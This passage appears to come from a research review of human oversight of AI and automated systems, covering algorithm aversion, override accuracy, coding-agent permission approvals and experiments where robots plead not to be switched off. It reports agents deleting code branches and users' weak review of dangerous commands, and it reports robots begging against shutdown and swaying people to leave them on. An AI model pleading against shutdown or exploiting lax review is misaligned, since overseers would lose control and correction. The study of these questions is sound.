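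OpenAI's rule on sycophancy targets models that accept correction too easily. Anthropic's ban on manipulation applies more directly to what the consultants encountered, because flattering someone into dropping a valid objection is manipulative even if every statistic is true. Anthropic's safety clause concerns people's ability to oversee and correct the model itself, so it matters more when someone wants to stop a system than when they dispute one of its answers.

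A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants its model to do, but not of what the model does. Anthropic also releases evaluations of how far Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. Overseers would benefit most from knowing how often the model's hedged and unhedged answers are wrong, and how often it changes its answer after valid and invalid objections.

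## What people do after seeing a system fail

An overseer who learns little from a model's hedges may learn more from seeing it make a mistake. If a coding agent deletes a file that a developer needed, the developer will probably think less of the agent, and might read its commands more closely or go back to writing the code by hand. Closer reading is useful if the agent is likely to make similar mistakes again, but switching to writing by hand does harm if the developer makes more mistakes than the agent.

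### The forecasting experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which 2,367 people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human. In the first, 361 participants read business school applications and predicted each student's percentile rank among their classmates. Beforehand, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

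Betting on the model was the better choice in every experiment. Human forecasters made 15% to 29% more error than the model when forecasting for the business students, and nearly twice as much error as the model on a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that made the comparison, even those people bet on the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

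Confidence ratings from the first experiment, on a five-point scale, show what changed:

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

The model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The drop was only about half a point, but it made the two ratings equal, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human. They had to bet entirely on one or the other, so a modest change in confidence could reverse their choice.

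Wounded pride can't fully explain this, because the same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant. Some loss of confidence in the model was also reasonable. People who saw only its results learned that a "sophisticated" model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, but learned nothing about how large their own errors would be. That doesn't justify the loss of confidence among people who saw both sets of results, especially in the airline task, where the model's errors were half as large as their own.

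### Why one mistake can count for more in a machine

People in these experiments tended to think that algorithms are better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this would expect a machine to be more likely than a colleague to repeat an error. That is partly true of a fixed formula, which makes the same error every time it gets the same input.

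High expectations also make an error more informative. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a machine is right 99% of the time, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is faulty and right only 70% of the time. A single error should raise their estimate of that chance to 77%, and lower the accuracy they expect from 96% to 77%. Now suppose they are 90% sure that a colleague is right 85% of the time, and think there is a 10% chance that the colleague is right only 75% of the time. By the same correct reasoning, one error should lower the accuracy they expect from the colleague by less than a percentage point.

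That reasoning justifies a sharp reaction to one surprising error, but 15 side-by-side comparisons should outweigh that error. People also sometimes react too little. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues with grammar, travel and picture questions, people revised their estimates of an assistant's accuracy only about half as much as they should have.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference: people relied more on algorithmic judgment than on human judgment. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because people in the first forecasting experiment who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves. They lost that preference only after seeing the model make mistakes.

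According to Logg and colleagues, earlier research found aversion to algorithms partly in matters of taste, where people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and partly in cases where people had seen an algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was betting on a stranger than when it was betting on themselves, although this compares separate experiments.

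An overseer could trust a new system too much at first and too little after a bad week, even though its accuracy has not changed.

### A little control restores use

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested a remedy for people's reluctance to use imperfect algorithms. Its 288 participants learned that a model's predictions of students' maths scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

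The size of the adjustment people could make had little effect on whether they chose the model. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move it by only two. People with some control also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. But greater control didn't always improve accuracy. In the airline task, people who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount forecast no more accurately than those who had no control. In a final experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were also more tolerant of its errors.

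This is useful to a company that wants people to use an accurate model, but it is more worrying for oversight, because someone who can move a forecast by only two percentiles cannot correct one that is wrong by 40. If people are nearly as satisfied with a token control as with a useful one, an override button may make them comfortable with a system without letting them prevent serious errors.

### When overriding makes the result worse

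Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, while the person overseeing it is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 30 of every 100 questions, with the AI right on 22.5 of those and the person right on 7.5. The table shows what happens if the person overrides some of these disagreements without being able to tell which ones the AI got wrong.

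| Disagreements overridden | Overrides per 100 questions | AI errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| One in three | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 85% |
| Two in three | 20 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
| All | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 75% |

Overrides reduce accuracy on average, because three in four replace a right answer with a wrong one. To improve on the AI, the person must be right in more than half of the cases they override. They might achieve that by overriding only when they know something the AI doesn't, such as a patient's history that it never received. Dell'Acqua's theorem about the benefit of underestimating an AI doesn't apply to someone who errs this often.

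The person can still use the disagreements to decide which answers to check. The AI is wrong on 25% of the 30 questions where the two disagree and on under 4% of the others. If the person looked up the answers to those 30 in a reliable source instead of trusting their own judgment, joint accuracy would rise to 97.5%.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, observed people harmfully overriding an AI in a lie-detection experiment. They gave each of 373 people ten short accounts of events such as car accidents, half of which contained lies. A fictitious AI lie detector's verdict appeared beside each account, on a slider running from certain lie to certain truth, and participants set a slider of their own. One group knew that its detector was 89% accurate, and the other knew that its detector was 54% accurate.

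The better detector rated a randomly chosen truthful account as more truthful than a randomly chosen deceptive one 90% of the time. Participants who could see its verdicts did so only 76% of the time. With the weaker detector, participants scored 57% and the detector scored 54%, which is not a significant difference. Loconte and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which an algorithm was 69% accurate by itself, but accuracy fell back to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

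Participants mostly resisted accusations of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the better detector's "lie" verdicts about 17 points towards truth, but its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points towards a lie. The more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further they moved from it. The slider may explain part of this pattern, since anyone who stays near the middle will be further from a confident verdict. But the absolute size of the gap would then also have grown with confidence for "truth" verdicts, and it did not.

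Caution about calling someone a liar would not by itself have reduced the score. If participants had only demanded stronger evidence before accusing anyone, they would have ranked the accounts in the same order as the detector and matched its 90%, but they changed the order, usually for the worse. Overconfidence probably contributed. People generally detect lies no better than chance, yet participants with the 89% detector rated their own performance slightly above the detector's, and people who rated themselves more highly departed further from the verdicts. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, notes that nobody earned anything for being accurate, so people might defer more when mistakes have consequences for them.

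These participants had not seen the detector fail. People can override a system that performs better than they do simply because they overrate themselves, and seeing it make an error gives them another reason to override it.

### How serious the error is and when it comes

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied the error while holding accuracy constant. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, either serious or minor, on the first image, the last image or a random one. The others saw no mistakes.

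Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." When the error came first, some participants said their opinion of the system recovered as it got the remaining images right.

It makes sense for people to check a system more closely when its errors are more severe, since checking can then prevent more harm. It is harder to justify letting the timing of an error affect oversight. A recent error might mean that something has just broken, but otherwise 13 right answers out of 14 are the same evidence of reliability wherever the error falls. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect of timing by arranging for a system's outputs to end on a success.

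The evidence is suggestive at best. Each combination of role, severity and timing had only about 23 people. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no error, the extra effect of a serious error coming last was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military role, but that doesn't establish that the two roles differ. Participants rated their trust straight after the last image and never had to check or override anything, so the effect on oversight is unknown.

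### False alarms

Every error in that experiment was a false alarm, in which the system flagged a harmless image as dangerous. False alarms can make a system seem less capable than missed threats do, because the operator sees every false alarm but may not notice a missed threat. After enough false alarms, the operator may ignore the alarm or turn it off.

The alarm in the earlier example catches every fault but gives about ten false warnings for each real one. If it costs $10 to investigate an alarm and $1,000 to miss a fault, investigating all 11 alarms costs $110 and saves $1,000. Turning the alarm off would be a bad mistake, and ignoring it would make financial sense only if fewer than one alarm in 100 were real.

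A less sensitive alarm can sometimes protect operators better, because they may ignore some warnings from an alarm that is often wrong. Suppose one alarm catches every fault, while a second catches only 80% but gives a tenth as many false warnings, so that nearly half of its warnings are real. If operators investigate half of the first alarm's warnings and all of the second's, they will catch 50% of faults with the first and 80% with the second.

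Believing that a danger is serious can also keep people responding to an unreliable alarm. Freel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's tolerance of false alarms depends heavily on how bad they think the consequences of ignoring one would be. For example, someone might put up with a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast, but mute a phone app that is wrong just as often.

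### Following a robot that had just got lost

An obvious failure sometimes hardly changes people's behaviour. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). For half of the 26 participants in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and circled before finding the right one.

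While the participants were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot.

The researchers then tried worse failures with other volunteers. In some cases an experimenter said the robot had broken down, and in others the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that, in total, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not.

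The same researchers had expected a different result because of their work with virtual robots. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way out of two computer mazes and chose before each whether to use a robot guide. In a version that simulated an emergency, about half of those whose robot failed in the first maze declined its help in the second, compared with one in 30 of those whose robot had guided them well.

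A second version offered a $1 bonus for a quick exit. After a failure, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points, but 70% still used it again, compared with 83% of those whose robot had done well. Some said that poor guidance was better than none, and others expected the robot to improve or were curious. People may keep using a system they have lost confidence in if they see no better option.

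Most people in the smoky hallway study reported noticing the robot's earlier mistake, so whether people notice the failure can't explain why the results differed from those in the maze. They may have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting was weak evidence of whether the robot could find a fire exit. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some followed it even then.

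Whether people were explicitly asked to choose probably mattered too. The maze program stopped and asked whether they wanted the robot's help, as Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose a forecaster. Nobody asked the people in the hallway, and many of them never noticed the exit sign. Wagner et al. suggest that they may not have realised they had a choice. In an earlier virtual version of the office emergency, the robot did ask people whether they wanted guidance, and far fewer accepted after it took a roundabout route to the meeting room.

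Stress is another possible explanation. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and likely to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. However, some participants said they had not felt in danger, or had assumed the smoke was part of the experiment. They might have trusted the researchers to keep them safe more than they trusted the robot. Following a robot may also be the usual response to an alarm. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), which tested 112 people with an unexpected smoke alarm, about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

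People may do what a machine asks even when they believe it is dangerous. Wagner et al. describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

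## How people supervise coding agents

A developer who uses a coding agent makes many small decisions each day about what to let it do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each led to around ten actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it.

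The user can approve each action before it happens, let the agent run without asking, or watch it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Developers usually also review the finished code, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's own log in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of a project's code from a remote server.

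### What users approve and what they reject

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. Neither figure shows whether users read the prompts, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if only 3% were unwanted.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they don't simply accept whatever it proposes. They rejected a smaller share of its requests to take actions such as listing files, and Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, because plans arrive less often and concern decisions that users mostly make themselves. But the two rates would differ even if people read both equally carefully, because a plan gives users more to object to than a request to list some files, and rejecting a plan may just be how a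 user asks for changes.

Many permission prompts never appear because users have disabled them in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An allow rule saves clicking, but it applies the user's opinion on the day they wrote it to every later command it covers. A rule that allows any Python script, for example, also covers scripts the agent has not written yet.

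Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people seldom report deletions they prevented.

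### The planted command

Anthropic also tested whether people would stop a harmful command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company published the experiment to support making that check the default.

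The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue probably doesn't explain most of the failures. About 83 in 100 testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. If fatigue caused the entire later decline, it added only 12 approvals per 100 testers.

The setting probably explains some of the rest. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a directory were deleted, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer with a week of unsaved work has much more reason to read a command before approving it. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch at work, and an even poorer guide to what careful review could achieve. Anthropic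 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic had a product change to defend, and outside researchers have not yet repeated the experiment. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agreed in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's broader security claims.

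The decline within sessions may have other causes. Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click through them quickly. Fifty harmless commands are also evidence that the agent is reliable, so a tester who reads less carefully after them may have come to trust the agent more instead of growing tired. A break halfway through would help separate fatigue from trust, since it should relieve fatigue without giving the tester new information about the agent.

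People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task. People blocked about 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

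The better result fits the low-prevalence effect, but it may also have helped that Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions. Wording and content clearly mattered, because 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport and only 21% approved the public post.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

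Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they oversee the agent. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run steps in when it goes wrong. The tester experiment partly supports this, since people who catch only 5% to 17% of dangerous commands lose little protection when they stop approving commands. They may also have more attention left to check whether the agent is solving the right problem.

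People mostly interrupt coding agents for reasons other than preventing damage. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

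Interrupting a coding agent works well against mistakes that build up over several minutes, such as an unnecessary rewrite of a working program. It is much less useful against a deletion, which may finish before the developer has read the command.

The two trends may also come from different people. Some experienced users might approve everything automatically without watching, while others watch closely and interrupt often. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they used no more safeguards than others did. The survey therefore found no sign that they made up for the extra autonomy with closer checks elsewhere.

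Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of these findings are self-reported, and none of them shows cause and effect.

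Anthropic suggests other explanations for the trends it found. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up was also an unusually heavy user, and may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run on its own.

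As people gain experience with coding agents, they probably change how they oversee the agent's direction. But they probably oversee individual dangerous commands less, although that oversight may have been weak to begin with.

### Longer runs and better models

Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. If people were giving agents more freedom only because the models had improved, turn length should have jumped with each new model, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. It suggested that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, while the product itself improved.

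The smooth rise is weaker evidence about perceived capability, because beliefs can lag behind improvements in the models, as they lagged behind the evidence in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. Some developers might need days of good results before leaving an agent alone for half an hour, and others might need weeks or months. The average would then rise smoothly even if the models improved in sudden steps, and it would rise the same way if developers were gradually getting into the habit of leaving agents alone.

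Turn length is also a loose measure of oversight, since a developer could watch the agent for all 45 minutes or leave after the first minute. Only the very longest turns grew, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users joined.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have intervened less because they thought more highly of the agent, or because it needed less correction.

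Users who know a task well can keep an agent working unsupervised for longer without trusting it more, because a precise instruction can keep it working longer than a vague one. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a prompt from a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions reached a verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. However, an AI model rated people's expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so the ratings may reflect how well the session went.

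### Defects that pass the tests

Silent errors in an agent's code, unlike dangerous commands, are not visible in the prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would find such errors. Their 36 participants, who ranged from beginners to advanced programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed the tests, and on two it passed the tests despite a defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

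In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the error.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so an employer could not have used their confidence to decide which code needed another look.

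Most of them did check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these steps. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect on their screen and misread it. Reluctance to check can explain at most the six cases where nobody went beyond the required tests and some of the cases where people checked superficially. In many of the others, people seem to have lacked the skill to choose a test that would reveal the defect or to understand its result.

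Differences between participants also suggest that skill mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After a visible failure in the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when these came in the next task, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success may undo the effect.

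That conclusion depends on a 9% fix rate from only six participants, which would have been 27% if they had fixed two more defects. The share of participants who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, although the difference between the two groups remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If a failure only made people careful for a while, their performance should then have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%, so chance probably exaggerated the result.

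The effects of feedback on people's own mistakes may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests, but they recognised the defect more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

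These measurements largely leave out perceived capability. Participants rated their confidence in their final solution, not in the agent, and someone can be confident in a solution because they trust their own checking. However, in the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 AI users, one described the effect of perceived capability: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### Belief, fatigue, habit and skill

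Other developers give different reasons for checking less. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, and 57% were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. Both findings at least partly reflect perceived capability. But 34% said they had simply become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee said, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring."

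That developer had grown used to the requests, which can happen without thinking more highly of the agent. Another interviewee described barely reviewing code when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. If a developer approves 200 commands because they are tired, showing them the agent's mistakes may do little to make them check the next command more carefully.

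Records of real code reviews show that people visibly scrutinized AI agents' code less over time, but not why. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

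Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because they expect people whose trust had grown for good reasons to approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. But justified trust can also reduce inspection. Under the checking threshold, someone who correctly believes that the code has improved has less reason to inspect it, and better code also leaves less to comment on. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, so they couldn't rule out a justified change in belief.

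In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having 32 practitioners review human-written code. The researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model, and rotated the labels so that different people saw the same passage with and without one. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in more complex passages, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly.

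The label may have attracted attention partly because it came with highlighting and an invented prompt, which 14 reviewers used as a guide. The researchers also didn't measure whether people found the faults in the code. Still, these programmers did not spend less time on code when they believed AI had written it. In the Greek grading experiment, teachers corrected harsh grades less when they thought an AI had suggested them. The effect of an AI label therefore seems to depend on what people in a profession already expect of AI.

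The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues offers little evidence that believing agents are dangerous makes developers more careful. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported giving approval without close review more often than other developers did.

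Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more commands, but the link between awareness and approval remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A similar pattern could also arise if some people tend to choose more options or higher ratings in surveys. Knowledge of an incident may also be too general to help with the next prompt, since a developer who has heard that an agent deleted a database still has to work out whether this script will delete one.

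## Why people hesitate to switch a system off

A developer who interrupts a coding agent usually wants it to do the job differently, but switching a system off ends the job and sometimes the system itself. People may hesitate to switch a system off even when they have a good reason to and could do so easily.

People who think a system is highly capable might hesitate to switch it off for several reasons. If it plays a game well or talks fluently, it may seem alive, so that switching it off feels like hurting it. They may also think it knows better than they do, and so assume there is a good explanation for its odd behaviour. Or they may rely on it so heavily that they can't easily do without it.

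The way to reduce people's hesitation to switch a system off depends on why they hesitate. If a clinic has no other way to book appointments, telling its manager that the machine feels nothing won't help. Nor will a backup booking system help someone who feels cruel switching the machine off. Most of the experiments on this hesitation are about robots that seem alive.

### The iCat experiment

*Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people hesitate longer before switching off a more intelligent robot. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, as a team with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a moving face. The robot suggested which colours to try, giving some participants good suggestions and others poor ones. It was also agreeable with some participants, asking politely whether it could make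 a suggestion, and disagreeable with others, insisting that it was its turn.

Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the instruction over a walkie-talkie, the robot immediately pleaded with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until the robot stopped talking. The researchers measured the time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

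| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor suggestions** | 11.8 seconds (11 people) | 17.7 seconds (11 people) |
| **Good suggestions** | 15.3 seconds (8 people) | 34.5 seconds (8 people) |

People hesitated almost three times as long before switching off the intelligent, agreeable robot as the unintelligent, disagreeable one (34.5 seconds against 11.8). But those robots differed in both traits. Averaged across agreeable and disagreeable robots, intelligence, in the form of good suggestions, added about 10 seconds, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Agreeableness added about 13 seconds (p = 0.015). Good suggestions seemed to matter much more when the robot was agreeable, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two traits reinforce each other.

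All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, so the experiment measured delay rather than refusal. Turning the dial took a second or two, so nearly all the delay came before people touched it. Some people may have delayed just because they were listening to the robot. The times also varied widely among the eight people with the intelligent, agreeable robot (the standard deviation was 23 seconds), so one or two slow participants could have raised that group's average a lot. Bartneck and colleagues advise treating the results "with great care".

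Bartneck and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the intelligent robot seemed more alive. Enjoyment is an unlikely explanation, because people liked playing with the intelligent robot less. Cost is harder to rule out, because a cleverer robot may seem more expensive and people would hesitate longer before destroying something expensive. Bartneck and colleagues reply that someone about to kill a horse would probably think about taking a life before thinking about the price. But this assumes that people saw the robot as something like a living animal, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. The researchers had not asked participants how alive the robot seemed, and planned to do so in a later study.

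### A robot that asks to stay on

Every iCat pleaded to stay on, so the experiment couldn't show whether the plea made a difference. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this with Nao, a small humanoid robot, in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

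With some participants, the robot Nao was sociable and joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With others, it was functional, recording each answer and moving on. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch Nao off if they wanted to. In about half of the sessions, Nao replied, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

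Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on. Only one of the 42 who did not hear it did so. The 14 people who left it on could give more than one reason:

| Reason for leaving the robot on | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for it | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Had been given a choice | 3 |
| Wanted to see whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| Feared doing something wrong | 2 |
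| Surprised by its behaviour | 1 |

The participants' most common reasons were about the robot's feelings or wishes. Nobody seems to have thought that the robot knew something they didn't, or that they needed it for anything. This is better evidence than the iCat delays that seeming alive can protect a machine from being switched off, because the participants explained their decision.

The objection also delayed people who did switch the robot off, but mainly after a functional conversation:

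| | Nao objected | Nao did not object |
|---|---|---|
| **Sociable conversation** | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| **Functional conversation** | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected the sociable robot to cause the longest delay. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a previously businesslike robot contradicted people's impression of it, and that people needed time to make sense of the change. If so, surprise caused part of the delay, and people might hesitate less the second time. The style of conversation had no significant effect on how many people left the robot on. People liked the sociable robot more and felt more stress after switching it off, but liking it did not explain how long they hesitated.

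People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whether or not it objected. The attitude scale includes the worry that something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings, so this fits the idea that believing robots are dangerous makes people quicker to switch them off. But the scale also measures general discomfort, such as feeling paranoid when talking to a robot, and the researchers did not vary anyone's attitudes.

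The voice had only offered a choice, so leaving Nao on did not defy anyone. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes a similar experiment in Hungary, in which 106 students were told beforehand to switch Nao off when they had finished a task. When they were about to do so, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

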